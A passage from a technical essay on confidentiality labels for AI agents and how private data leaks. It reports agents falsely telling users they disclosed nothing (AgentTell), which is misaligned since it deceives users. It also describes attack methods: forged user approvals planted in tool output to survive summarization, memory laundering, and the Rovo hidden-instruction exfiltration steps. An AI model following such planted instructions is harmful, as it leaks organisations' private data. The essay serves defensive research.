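Someone would have to foresee the combination, though, and the restriction would also apply to every harmless document that drew on both.

### What a model can infer from public text

An agent can also use a few clues in public text to search for information the text leaves out. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could name the person behind an online account. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages, so the researchers knew who they were. The researchers had a model summarize each user's posts and stories and remove names, account handles and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search then tried to identify each user.

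The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly, or 67 percent, and 25 incorrectly. For nearly all the rest it gave no answer. When it did give a name, it was usually right:

226 ÷ (226 + 25) = 90 percent

Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, the agent identified 25 to 52 percent.

The researchers acknowledge that these people were easier to find than most, since someone who links to a LinkedIn page isn't trying to hide. A more realistic test used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. Among 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, the agent appeared to identify 9 correctly and 2 incorrectly, though the researchers judged the matches by hand and could not be certain. A skilled investigator could have used the same clues, but the work would have taken hours and was rarely worth doing. Lermen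 and colleagues conclude that this "practical obscurity" no longer protects people who post under pseudonyms.

Suppose one of the twelve pages in Case A is a forum thread in which an anonymous employee of the competitor complains about coming price cuts. To judge whether the complaint is reliable, the agent works out who wrote it and puts the name in the memo. Every source is public, but the memo could get the employee fired. If the agent were as accurate as the one in the Hacker News test, about one in ten of the names it gave would be wrong. A source rule can't help, because no input has a stricter label for the memo to inherit. These tests don't measure how often an agent would do this without being asked.

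### What the choice of pages reveals

An outsider may be able to infer the original request from an agent's research. Costa and colleagues recognize that outsiders may see tool calls and their arguments. Even a visit to a public page can appear in the site's analytics.

*Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) studied an observer, such as an internet provider, that sees which sites an agent contacts and when, but not its searches or the contents of the pages. The researchers showed a language model five example tasks with the sites visited for each, then had it reconstruct 20 other tasks from the sites alone. Another model scored the reconstructions from 0 to 1, and for the open-source agent GPT Researcher they averaged 0.77 on the purpose of the task and 0.52 on its specific subjects. An observer would therefore find it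 easier to learn that somebody was comparing prices than which prices they were comparing.

Research agents visit 70 to 140 domains for a single request, which gives such an observer a lot of information. Jeong and colleagues name competitor analysis as one of the business uses at risk. They assumed that the user did not hide the sites with a VPN or encrypted address lookups, so a company that uses these would reveal less to its internet provider.

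A search provider sees more, because it receives the queries. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) gave a model only an agent's web queries and had it guess facts from a company's internal documents. In their example, an agent searches twice for a fictional grocer's online traffic growth in 2020, then includes the figure 15 percent in a search for something else. No query identifies 15 percent as the growth rate, but an observer can guess that the agent found the answer and used it in the next search.

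The leak rate depended heavily on the agent's training. A small open model, Qwen3-4B, leaked private information in 34.0 percent of its attempts. Training it only to complete more tasks raised this to 51.8 percent, while training it to protect privacy as well lowered it to 6.5 percent. The privacy-trained model also completed more tasks than the original and made more searches, but it named the company in 16.8 percent of its queries instead of 42.9 percent. Nearly all the tasks involved internal documents, so they are closer to Case B than to Case A, where the employee's request is the private document that the queries could reveal.

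An agent can also reveal its task to a website through the pages it opens. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) showed that a hostile site could reconstruct much of a user's question from those choices. Across four agents, the reconstructions had an average F1 score of 0.89, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed concepts and wrong guesses. With FIDES in place, the score was still 0.87. The agent's choice of pages is an implicit flow, like the choice between two public brochures, so a check on outgoing text would not detect it. When the software downloaded every linked page and the agent chose among the local copies, the score fell to 0.39, but this took more than four times as many page requests.

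Companies that provide tools to agents are in a similar position. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026) reports that an agent's tool calls can reveal facts about its user that they never explicitly disclosed.

Telling the agent to be discreet doesn't reliably prevent this. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTell*, instructed browsing agents not to tell any website about the user's personal details. Each test site offered a neutral option that completed the task as well as the revealing ones. Agents that had learned a private fact from the user's records still picked the option that gave it away in 61.1 percent of sessions. In about a third of those, the agent then told the user it had disclosed nothing.

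The finished memo can also reveal the plan, even if the agent never mentions it. If the memo covers licensing rules, warehouse rents and a competitor's prices in one region, the partner can guess why the company wanted it.

### When every request is private

Defenders of the source rule can reply that the memo in Case A does have a private source, namely the employee's request. If the company overrides the default and makes the request readable only by employees, the memo's label becomes

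(trusted, employees) ⊔ (untrusted, everyone) = (untrusted, employees)

The permitted-flow policy now keeps the memo from the partner, whether the agent repeated the plan, named the forum poster or only chose revealing topics. The reply is formally correct, because the request shaped the whole memo and a system that tracks sources should count the request as one of them.

But the company would get the same result for a request about train times. Joining labels can never add readers, so no artifact could have a wider audience than the request that started it. If every request is restricted to employees, every artifact is too, and the agent can never produce a public file unless somebody declassifies it. The source rule would then treat Case A as a private workspace does. It would still limit the memo in Case B to the sales team, which is an improvement on one label for the whole workspace.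 But it would no longer allow documents built from public sources to be public, as it was meant to.

Labeling every request public avoids this but exposes the plan. The source rule in Case A helps only if a company separates the requests that reveal something from those that don't.

### Telling revealing requests apart

Shahriar and colleagues give a definition that suggests a test. In their terms, an agent's action can leak a secret if its probability depends on the secret, once one allows for what the observer already knows. The same idea applies to a request. It reveals something about the plan if

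Pr(request | plan) ≠ Pr(request | no plan)

In words, would somebody at the company have been just as likely to ask for this if there were no plan? Bayes' rule shows how much an observer could learn from the difference:

odds of a plan afterward = odds before × Pr(request | plan) ÷ Pr(request | no plan)

Suppose one company in 50 is planning to enter the market, so the odds start at 1 to 49. Suppose also that a company with such a plan is eight times as likely as others to look up the competitor's prices. After seeing that request, an observer would put the odds at 8 to 49, or a 14 percent chance. If the company then looks up licensing rules and warehouse rents, and each of these is also eight times as likely under a plan, the odds become

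(8 × 8 × 8) to 49 = 512 to 49

which is a 91 percent chance. The numbers are invented, and the multiplication assumes that the three requests are related only through the plan. But they show how a company could approve each request separately and still give the plan away.

Nobody in an office will calculate these odds, but people can ask a few practical questions, such as whether a request contains anything only an insider would know. The employee's sentence about entering the market is inside information, but an agent doesn't need it to "summarize the prices on these twelve pages." The employee could leave that sentence out, or software could label it separately and keep it from the agent doing the research. This works only when the task doesn't depend on the secret. An agent couldn't find out "whether we could undercut them when we launch in spring" without being told about the launch.

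A request also reveals less when it is routine. A company that reviews every competitor's prices each month reveals little with one more review, because it would have done the review even with no plan behind it. The company could approve the wording of such recurring tasks in advance, label those requests public and treat anything else as private. That would follow the principle of fail-safe defaults while still allowing some memos to be labeled public.

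The company should also consider who will see the research and whether they can connect it to the company. Gurung and colleagues' privacy-trained agent benefited from leaving the company's name out of most searches. Leaving out the name wouldn't help with the partner, who knows who sent the memo.

The decision is hard to delegate. Even the employee who knows about the plan may not notice that a request hints at it. Software can recognize a request that matches an approved one word for word, but it would need access to the plan to assess a new one.

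### What the other rules catch

A content rule can catch some of these problems. If the company has registered its plan for the battery plant, a model with that record can block a memo that pieces the plan together from public pages. The checker can also apply a general ban on naming private individuals, which would catch the forum poster without anyone having listed the name in advance. For the failures in this section, one would expect roughly these results:

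| What gives something away | Source rule, request public | Content rule | Location rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public facts that add up to a registered secret | Sent | Probably caught | Held |
| Public facts that add up to something nobody foresaw | Sent | Missed | Held |
| The name of an anonymous poster | Sent | Caught if the checker looks for names | Held |
| The plan, repeated from the request | Sent | Caught if registered | Held |
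| Topics that hint at the plan | Sent | Probably missed | Held |
| A search query that states the plan | Sent | Caught if registered and the checker reads queries | Not covered |
| The pattern of pages opened | Allowed | Missed | Not covered |

The strongest argument for the location rule is that it holds back memos that are revealing because of an unforeseen combination or a choice of topic, without anyone having to predict the problem. But it also holds back the ordinary price summary, and whoever releases it has to look for the same hidden connections that the other rules missed. An employee who checks a memo one sentence at a time is likely to approve a mosaic, because each sentence is harmless on its own.

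None of the three rules, as set up in the table, prevents an observer from learning the plan through the pages an agent opens. Labeling the request private could prevent this, but only if the software also stopped the agent from opening outside pages without approval.

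## How sensitive content can end up under a public label

In those examples, anyone could read every source, so the public labels were at least accurate. The source rule can also put a public label on material that outsiders could never read. Sometimes nobody labeled the source, or someone copied a secret onto a public page. In other cases, the source had the right label, but the software lost it when an agent rewrote the text.

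### Sources with no label

When a tool returns unlabeled results, FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework labels them untrusted and public by default. Microsoft calls this secure by default because a tool that a developer forgot to label "fails closed rather than open", but that is true only for integrity. If the tool returns sensitive data, that data is labeled public too.

Suppose a developer connects an agent to the company's salary database and forgets to label the results. When the agent looks up a salary, its context becomes untrusted and public. The file-writing tool requires a trusted context, so it won't run, and an attacker who had tampered with the database couldn't make the agent use it to overwrite a file. The tool that posts public comments requires only a public context, so the agent can post the salary.

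Another rule in the documentation wouldn't prevent the mistake. If a tool only transforms the data it receives, as a summarizer does, its unlabeled result can take the combined label of its inputs. A summary of a private document would then be labeled private. But the input to a salary lookup is an employee's name, which may well be public, so applying this rule to it could label the salary public too.

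Content that doesn't come from a tool gets an even more lenient default, trusted and public, because Microsoft assumes developers control it. If a developer pastes internal prices into the agent's standing instructions without a label, the software treats those prices as public too.

Microsoft presents FIDES mainly as a defense against prompt injection, and its public default for unlabeled tools makes sense for that threat. With a private default, using an unlabeled clock or calculator would make the context private, and the agent would then need approval to post any public comment. A company that worries more about leaks can change the default to private. FIDES's trial mode is a poor way to find missing labels because it only logs what it would have blocked, and a salary labeled public breaks no rule, so it never appears in the log.

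Some research systems handle missing labels more strictly. *SPA* describes software that rejects an agent's plan if a stored item has no label. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) designed a memory system that treats an item with missing records as having an unknown source, no user confirmation and the highest level of risk.

Developers also have to declare the most sensitive data that each outgoing tool may receive. A private label can keep data out of a public comment only if the comment tool has such a limit. Office software can have the same gap. Bertram (2026) warns in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* that a file can be marked Highly Confidential while no data loss prevention rule for Copilot checks that label.

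### Secrets on public pages

Microsoft's sample code labels a bug report public if it is filed in a public repository and private if it is filed in a private one. But a customer may paste an error log containing a password into a public report, or an employee may attach the wrong spreadsheet. The public label still correctly describes who can read the report, even though its contents are sensitive. An agent that reads the report may then copy the password into a summary, a memory entry and an email, all labeled public.

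Another copy of a leaked secret can still do harm. If somebody notices a leaked password and deletes it an hour later, the agent's copies remain. A copy from the company can also confirm that a leak was genuine. An extra copy may do no harm if the secret is something like a price list that every competitor has already downloaded.

Suppose one of the twelve pages in Case A is a forum post where a former employee published the company's prices. FIDES gives the memo the label (untrusted, everyone), and the permitted-flow policy lets it go to the partner. The label would be the same if the prices were invented. A content checker with the real price list could probably catch the leak, so checking the text works better here than tracing its sources.

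An attacker could also plant sensitive material, for example by posting stolen customer records on a page that agents are likely to read. A company whose agent reads the page might then store and forward the records under a public label. Research on planted text has focused on instructions, and it is hard to say how often planted secrets cause trouble.

### Summaries of long conversations

A correct label can also disappear when an agent summarizes its own work. Agents that run for hours have to do this because a model's context has a limited size. When the context is nearly full, the software has a model summarize the conversation, then discards the original and continues from the summary, a process programmers call compaction.

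Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, studied how nine open-source coding agents handle compaction, in which a model summarizes the conversation. Each agent initially stores every message with a field recording whether it came from the user or a tool. Four of the agents keep this field for compaction. The other five first merge the conversation into one string and mark each speaker with ordinary words, so if a web page contains the same words, the summarizing model can't distinguish the imitation from a real message.

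Dabirsiaghi placed a line in a tool's output that imitated the user's approval to run a command. Three models then each summarized the conversation five times with each agent's real summarizing prompt.

| What the summarizer receives | Agent | Summaries that recorded the line as the user's approval |
|---|---|---|
| One string of text | pi, opencode, Aider | 15 of 15 each |
| One string of text | OpenHands | 14 of 15 |
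| One string of text | Cline | 13 of 15 |
| Separate messages with a speaker field | Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Continue | 0 of 15 each |

The imitation marker accounted for most of the difference. In another test, on models from two companies, pi's summarizer attributed the line to the user 87 percent of the time with the marker and 6 percent without it. Conversation length made no difference, even at about 908,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that models process).

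An agent working from the summary ran the command in all five trials when the conversation was about 26,000 tokens long, but in only two of five when it was about 263,000. The agent ran the command at the same rates when the user really had approved it, so in longer conversations it was more cautious about the command itself and had not detected the forgery.

These tests measured whether untrusted text gained a user's authority. Private text can end up under a public label if it survives the summary and loses its original label. The study has some evidence on both. When Dabirsiaghi had pi's summarizer compact the same conversations five times in a row, the planted line survived all five rounds in 72 percent of them, and no summary recorded where it came from. The rate for private data could be quite different, because summarizers are supposed to preserve a user's standing instructions but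 might drop a private detail such as a price.

A summary can keep the speaker field and still reveal confidential content. Codex and Continue often kept the planted line but attributed it to a document the agent had read. That attribution is enough to defeat a forged approval, but a summary stating that "the internal price list gives $100" reveals the price even though it attributes the figure correctly.

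Dabirsiaghi also points out that the summaries have no field for each item's origin, so they lose that information even without an attack. They have no field for permitted readers either. The software can solve this by storing the label outside the text and giving each summary the join of the labels on everything the summary replaces. In FIDES, the context already has this label, so the software only needs to keep it when discarding the old messages.

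As a defense, Dabirsiaghi tested a program that compares what a summary attributes to the user with the user's actual messages. It caught 77 percent of the false attributions and wrongly flagged 2 percent of legitimate content. Telling the summarizer to ignore injected instructions prevented only 13 to 25 percent. A similar program could compare summaries with private files, but it would have the weaknesses of any similarity check.

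### Memory entries that lose their source

Many agents also write short notes for use in later sessions. Xu and colleagues tested these notes with pairs of tasks. In the first task, an agent read outside content and a model condensed it into a memory entry. In the second, the agent retrieved the entry and had a chance to take a risky action the user had not requested. In one example, a web page recommends a workflow, and the memory entry describes that workflow as the user's own.

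When Qwen2.5-14B wrote the entries, the attack succeeded in 93.3 percent of synthetic cases but only 49.0 percent of tasks adapted from the AgentDojo benchmark. On those tasks, though, 95.8 to 100 percent of entries across the models tested presented outside content as something like the user's history. Most of the models were small and are now old, and a current model might write more careful entries. A filter for prompt injection made no difference in the synthetic cases, because the rewritten entries no longer contained anything that looked like an attack. Similarly, a summary of a price list can omit the word "Confidential" that appeared at the top of the original.

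The researchers' defense stores a record of each entry's source outside the text, where the model writing the entry can't change it. Their rule is that each claim in memory can have no more authority than the least trusted source supporting it:

authority(claim) ≤ min(authority(source 1), …, authority(source *n*))

For confidentiality, the same rule would limit who may read a claim:

readers(claim) ⊆ readers(source 1) ∩ … ∩ readers(source *n*)

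With the source records intact, the software blocked every unauthorized high-risk action tested. The confidentiality version should be just as reliable if the software finds every source for a claim, since rewording the claim doesn't change who may read it. If it misses a source, the label may be too lenient. Xu and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping every possible source when the match is unclear.

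The system doesn't currently protect private data because it tracks only authority. It could rank an entry based on the company's own price list well above one based on a web page, but it has no rule about who may read the price list entry.

### Text that passes through a trusted tool

A trusted tool can hide where content came from, even when the memory system records sources carefully. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) simulated an attacker who tries to replace a fact in an agent's memory. Four trusted statements supported the fact, and the attacker added up to 50 false ones through a low-trust channel. The attack never succeeded when the software limited each statement's weight by its channel, but one false statement was enough when the software judged statements by how confident they sounded.

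Singh then sent the false statement through a tool that the agent trusted and that had taken in the attacker's data. The attack succeeded every time without taint tracking and failed every time with it. Taint tracking marks data from an untrusted source and anything derived from that data. Both results follow almost directly from the setup, because without tracking the false statement had the tool's high rating.

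The tests were synthetic. Singh assigned the trust ratings by hand and did not build taint tracking that works across tools in general. The protection also blocked true corrections. When a reliable source had to use a low-trust channel, average accuracy fell from 100 to 54 percent.

The finding applies to confidentiality for the same reason it applies to trust. Suppose a company puts a public label on everything its translation service returns. If an agent sends the service a private contract, the translation is labeled public too. In FIDES, this mistake would do little harm if the agent had read the contract itself, because its context would already be labeled private. The mistake would matter if the service opened the contract directly and the agent saw only the translation.

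*SPA* avoids this by joining the labels of a tool's inputs with a fixed label for the tool, which can make the result stricter but never more lenient. Microsoft's framework instead lets a developer give a tool a fixed integrity level that replaces the one inherited from its inputs. Microsoft recommends this for tools that bring in new data, not for tools that transform data they receive.

### Binding authority to origin

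Louck (2026) argues in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* that these attacks share a cause. Many defenses decide what a memory entry may do based on its wording or a recorded link to its source. An attacker can get around both checks if the agent paraphrases the entry or a trusted tool repeats it. The attacker can also plant several copies that appear to confirm one another.

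Louck calls a defense malleable if any of these changes can raise an entry's authority without the consent of the user or another trusted party. Let D(x) be the authority that a defense gives entry *x*, and let τ be any series of such changes. A defense is non-malleable if

D(τ(x)) ≤ D(x) for every *x* and τ.

Louck's system meets this condition by recording an entry's origin when the entry is written and never inferring it later from the text. An entry from the user or a trusted tool can support an action. An entry from an outside source, or anything derived from one, can do so only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm the relevant value, such as a bank account number, or the user authorizes that exact action.

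Louck proved three theorems with a model checker, a program that explores every state a small system can reach. The model had three memory entries, at most two sessions and a requirement of two confirming sources.

1. **Wording and links are insufficient.** Any defense that relies on an entry's content, or on a link derived from it, allows a forbidden action. In the checker's counterexample, an outsider's text enters memory, the agent paraphrases it, and the agent acts on the paraphrase.
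2. **Recording the origin is necessary.** If the software doesn't record it at writing time, the system can reach a forbidden action.
3. **Origin-bound authority is sufficient.** With the two exceptions above, none of the 3,270 reachable states contains a forbidden action.

Louck also gives an argument, part of it worked out by hand, that the third result holds for any number of entries and sessions.

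The theorems assume that the software identifies each origin correctly from an authenticated channel and that the attacker can't forge the user's authorization. If an attacker takes over a trusted tool, its output gets the wrong label from the start. Requiring two independent sources limits the damage from one compromised tool only when the software knows that the value needs confirmation.

Louck then tested five setups on eight models. The table gives the percentage of attacks that led the agent to take the attacker's action.

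| Defense | Direct attack | Laundered attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 |
| Judging the content | 0 | 68 |
| Following links to sources | 0 | 47 |
| Information-flow control for a single session | 84 | 68 |
| Origin-bound authority | 0 | 0 |

Origin-bound authority still allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed. A stricter version of the link-based defense refused every action whose source was unclear, including legitimate ones. It stopped attacks that relied on summaries, but 74 percent of attacks routed through a trusted tool still succeeded.

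Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *PerMIT* that the baseline's failure in the fourth row doesn't mean every deployment of a system such as FIDES would fail. The baseline stands for such systems, and it treated anything retrieved from memory as trusted. Jiang and colleagues have a competing design, but their point is sound. The baseline did no better than no defense, as one would expect if labels are lost between sessions. This result should concern a company that uses FIDES during a session but stores the agent's notes without labels. It isn't evidence against FIDES when labels are stored with the notes.

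Recording the origin at writing time would also work for confidentiality, because the software can record a source's permitted readers at the same time. Confirmation by two sources would not work, because a price that two departments confirm is more likely to be right but no less secret.

Louck's system also wouldn't catch the problem in Case B, because it checks where the recipient's address came from, not what the email contains. The employee supplied the partner's address, so the system would send the memo with the company's prices in it.

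PerMIT comes closer to protecting private data. It treats all tool output as untrusted and hides it from the main model until a person or another model approves the exact text for a particular tool. Until then, the contents of a private file can't leak through a web address or search query. After approval, the main model can read the text and, by default, include it in calls to ordinary data tools. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that approval for one purpose doesn't guarantee confidentiality in later uses, and they describe an optional check that would fix this.

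### Carrying both labels from one request to the next

*SPA* combines stored origins with both kinds of label. For each request, a model writes a complete plan before any tool runs, and separate software checks the plan's labels. The planning model never sees tool results or the contents of stored artifacts. Suppose an employee asks the agent on Monday to summarize the internal price list, and on Tuesday to write the memo and email it to the partner.

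1. On Monday, the software stores the summary, its label (trusted, private) and a short description as three separate records.
2. On Tuesday, the planning model sees the description and writes a plan that retrieves the summary, combines it with web pages and emails the result.
3. The software restores the summary's original label and joins it with the label of the web pages. The memo's label is (untrusted, private).
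4. The email tool may send only public material to the partner, so the software rejects the plan before any of it runs.

Rewriting the summary with another model wouldn't remove its labels, because the new text would inherit the labels of everything that model received. The method also covers some implicit flows, since a step takes on the label of any condition that determines whether it runs.

The researchers tested the design on AgentDojo and on an extended version in which information from one request matters to a later one. With labels enforced, attacks succeeded in 0.0 percent of the original tests and 0.2 percent of the extended ones. Agents could retrieve an earlier result in 89.9 percent of the cases where they needed one, compared with 95.4 percent without labels. But when there was no attack, they completed 35.3 percent of the extended tasks, down from 62.5 percent without labels,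 mainly because the integrity checks rejected plans that used outside data in consequential actions. The attack success rates are overall figures, so they don't show how often the confidentiality half of the label prevented a leak.

Sensitive content in the employee's request can still end up under a public label, as it can in FIDES. The planning model receives records of earlier requests, so if the company labels requests public, the model could repeat the unannounced plan from Monday's request in Tuesday's email, where it would be labeled public.

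A wrong initial label also persists, as it does on a mislabeled office file. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, which covers 683 papers, found little evidence on how to repair items derived from a bad source.

### Direct evidence of private data getting out

One attack in Louck's benchmark, Trojan Hippo, is close to the confidentiality problem. The attack, which other researchers had published, plants a memory that later makes the agent send private data to an outsider. It succeeded 78 percent of the time both without a defense and against the defense that follows links to sources. A model that judged the content reduced this to 44 percent, and origin-bound authority reduced it to zero. Origin-bound authority worked because the outsider's address came from an untrusted source, so the result shows that laundered instructions can cause leaks but doesn't test labels on the private data itself.

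Cyberhaven's publishing test involved no attacker and is closer to Case B. According to Business Quarter, some of the agents' disclosures were information extracted from confidential records. The open-weight models leaked something in 57 runs, and in 41 of those they did not publish an entire confidential file. A check that only recognized the original files would have missed those 41 runs. An inherited label could have caught them because it would also have applied to the new report, but the test didn't use inherited labels.

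### Whether labels would have stopped the Rovo leak

Atlassian's Rovo is an agent that works across Jira, where teams track tasks, and Confluence, where they keep shared documents. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes how private material from both could reach an outsider:

1. An employee uploads a guide found online, which contains hidden instructions, and asks Rovo to organize some Jira tickets.
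2. Rovo reads the guide and searches the company's private tickets and documents.
3. Following the hidden instructions, Rovo opens a web address on the attacker's site and includes the private text in the address.
4. The attacker reads the text in the site's log.

No one had to approve any of this, and the chat afterward showed only ordinary suggestions about the tickets. The attack worked even when the company had turned off web search for Rovo, because that setting didn't disable the tool for opening web addresses. PromptArmor reported the problem to Atlassian in May 2026 and published its account after more than two months without a fix. The Hacker News (2026) reported that on July 8 Atlassian had fixed a separate flaw involving links, but that customers had no patch for the route through uploaded files. They could only limit which apps and groups had access to Rovo.

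Suppose Rovo had used FIDES-style labels, with company data marked trusted and readable only by employees. The outcome would have depended on the setup:

| Setup | Label when Rovo opens the address | Permitted flow | Trusted action | Either policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every label correct | untrusted, employees | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Uploaded guide marked trusted | trusted, employees | Stopped | Sent | Sent |
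| Jira and Confluence results unlabeled | untrusted, everyone | Sent | Stopped | Sent |
| No policy on the address tool | untrusted, employees | Sent | Sent | Sent |

Intact labels would have stopped this leak if the software had also checked them when Rovo opened an address. The mistake in the second row is easy to make because an employee supplied the guide, so software might treat it as part of a trusted request. The permitted-flow policy still works there, whatever the guide's label, because the attacker isn't an employee. The third row shows Microsoft's default for unlabeled tools, which lets the private tickets leave as public data. In the last row, the labels are right but nothing checks them.

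PromptArmor also found that Rovo displays images from addresses that the model writes in its answers. To display an image, the employee's software requests it from the site, and the address can contain private text. A check before each tool call might miss that request, because displaying an answer doesn't necessarily involve a tool. Checking whether the employee may read the answer wouldn't be enough either, since the employee is allowed to see the tickets. The software would have to treat the image request as a sink.

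Similar leaks have continued to appear in other products. In December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three ways an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send private data to an attacker without the user clicking anything.

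## What it costs to label too much as private

Treating unlabeled data as private would prevent some of these leaks, but it would also restrict harmless material. A memo that anyone could have written stays inside the company unless an employee stops work to release it. The label also passes to anything agents later produce from the memo. Researchers have measured some of these drawbacks, usually while testing a defense against prompt injection.

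### Label creep in a ten-step task

Suppose the agent in Case A finishes the memo in ten steps. Seven are web requests, one opens the company's memo template, and the last two save the memo and email it to the partner. The template holds nothing secret but sits in a folder marked private. Once the agent opens it, the agent's context stays labeled private for the rest of the task, and a person must approve any further web request or outside email.

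| When the agent opens the template | Steps marked private | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2, after one web request | 9 of 10 | 7 |
| Step 8, after all seven | 3 of 10 | 1 |

The memo could be identical in both cases. In general, if the first private read is step *k* of *n*, the private share of the task is

(n − k + 1) ÷ n

If that read is equally likely to come at any step, the average for a ten-step task is 55 percent. With *b* private reads at random steps, the average is

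(n + 1)/n × b/(b + 1)

which gives 73 percent for two reads and 82.5 percent for three. The first private read does most of the damage, so an agent may gain more by opening private files late than by opening fewer of them.

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, prove that if the software blocks an email because its label is too strict, nothing else the agent reads can unblock it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses the term "label explosion" for when every item ends up with every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything.

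How many of these labels are unnecessary depends partly on how much of its input a model uses. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined model calls in programs from 2,103 groups of related code repositories. Between 12 and 14 percent of the inputs inserted into prompts had no visible effect on the output, because the model ignored them, couldn't use them or refused the request. Judged only by whether the output used an input, the most-restrictive rule was therefore right for about seven inputs in eight.

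It may still have been too strict about many of those seven. The memo, for instance, uses the template's layout without revealing anything the company would want to protect. The researchers also reconstructed the inputs from the programs' code rather than observing live traffic. Most importantly, the unused share is probably higher for agents, because an agent's context collects files and messages for as long as the agent works, while an ordinary program fills a few gaps in a prompt.

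### Label spread in simulated teams

Companies often divide work among several agents, each with its own context, which might limit how far labels spread. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, using a simulation with no language model. A program generates random tasks, moves labels from agent to agent under fixed rules and counts the results. The study therefore shows how labels spread but does not directly measure how well real agents would work under them.

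In most of the experiments, each simulated task had 20 tool calls, some of which needed the results of others. The program divided the calls among the agents and marked some as sensitive. An agent that made a sensitive call, or received private material from another agent, stayed private until the task ended. Nobody could declassify anything. The researchers defined utility loss as

loss = private tool calls ÷ all tool calls

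By this measure, the two versions of the memo task score 0.9 and 0.3.

The measure overstates the harm because it counts every private call as a loss, even if no policy would have stopped it. It also counts the sensitive calls themselves, so a task with 10 sensitive calls out of 20 loses at least 50 percent under any design. To isolate the effect of design, the researchers subtracted the loss on an ideal network, in which two agents have a direct link only if one needs the other's results. They called the remainder excess loss.

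The arrangement of the agents mattered because a private message makes the receiving agent's context private, and everything that agent sends afterward is also labeled private. In a star, every result passes through one coordinator, so after the first private result, even results from agents that handled nothing sensitive are passed on as private. With five working agents and four sensitive calls, excess loss was about 5 percentage points for the star, 4 for a hierarchy and 3 for a ring. A mesh, in which every agent can contact every other, matched the ideal network. Across nine arrangements, those with denser links tended to have lower loss, with a rank correlation as strong as −0.96.

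Adding agents also reduced the loss, since each one has a separate context, but someone has to monitor the links between them. A mesh of *n* agents has

n(n − 1) ÷ 2

links, so going from 5 agents to 20 raises the number from 10 to 190. The researchers suggest sparser random networks as a compromise and mention one type that should need 70 percent fewer links than a mesh. The example of that type they tested with five agents happened to have 7 of the 10 possible links, so it saved only 30 percent.

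Grouping the sensitive tools helped in every arrangement. If one agent handles all the internal files and another does the web research, the second agent's context can stay public as long as it receives nothing private. A company could arrange the memo task this way without much trouble.

Gregory and colleagues conclude that design alone can't prevent the loss. That conclusion was almost certain from the start because their rules let labels rise but never fall. The size of the loss is more informative, because it shows that most of the loss came from the tasks themselves. With four sensitive calls out of 20, any design loses at least 20 percent, and the worst of the standard arrangements added about 5 points.

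Kravchenko and colleagues ran a related test with real models on 20 multistep office scenarios. Their system can suggest ways around a refusal and can do risky reading in a temporary context that it then discards. With both features, an agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna completed 87 to 89 percent of the tasks. It completed 56.5 percent without the temporary contexts and 35.0 percent without the suggestions. Across three models, agents with no enforcement completed 90.0 to 92.5 percent, but attacks on them often succeeded.

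Strict labels thus did little harm when an agent had a way to recover from a refusal, but a great deal when it didn't. The gap may be wider than in ordinary work, because the researchers built these scenarios to test accumulating labels and recovery, and the corresponding author works for a software vendor, Archestra. The policies also enforced other rules, such as the order of certain steps, so private labels account for only part of the gap.

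### FIDES on AgentDojo

The best-known figures on how much labels hinder an agent come from Costa and colleagues, who ran FIDES on the 97 user tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark. They compared it with a basic planner, using GPT-4o for both. The basic planner puts every tool result straight into the model's context, while FIDES keeps untrusted text out of the main model's context where it can.

Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. These counts come from the September 2025 revision of the paper. They exclude cases that the researchers found AgentDojo had misjudged or that their policies allowed, such as attacks that only changed the wording of an answer.

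The researchers then measured how many tasks each planner completed when nobody was attacking it:

| Setting | Basic, no checks | Basic, checks on | FIDES, no checks | FIDES, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 63.8% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 60.6% | 50.0% |

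The checks cut the basic planner's average in half, while FIDES lost only about 11 points. But even without them, FIDES scored 24 points lower than the basic planner because GPT-4o often mishandled the hidden text. With o1, a stronger model, that gap shrank to 6.3 points, and FIDES scored 16 points higher than the basic planner when both used the checks. Both models are old, and a current one would probably do better.

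A careful company would want to block some of the lost tasks. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which may include sending money. An attacker who could edit the file would control the payment. Refusing such a task counts as a failure in the table, although the policy worked as its designers intended.

The bigger limitation for the question of private labels is that FIDES hid text in these tests only if it was untrusted, never because it was confidential. Nearly all the failures Costa and colleagues describe happened because untrusted text had entered the context. An agent that reads twelve public web pages would have the same problem, and relabeling the memo from private to public wouldn't remove it.

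AgentDojo may also understate label creep. Kravchenko and colleagues excluded the benchmark from their tests because its tasks are short and usually end with a single goal, so a strict label has few later steps to block. They add that the latest models resist its attacks without any defense.

### Counting interruptions

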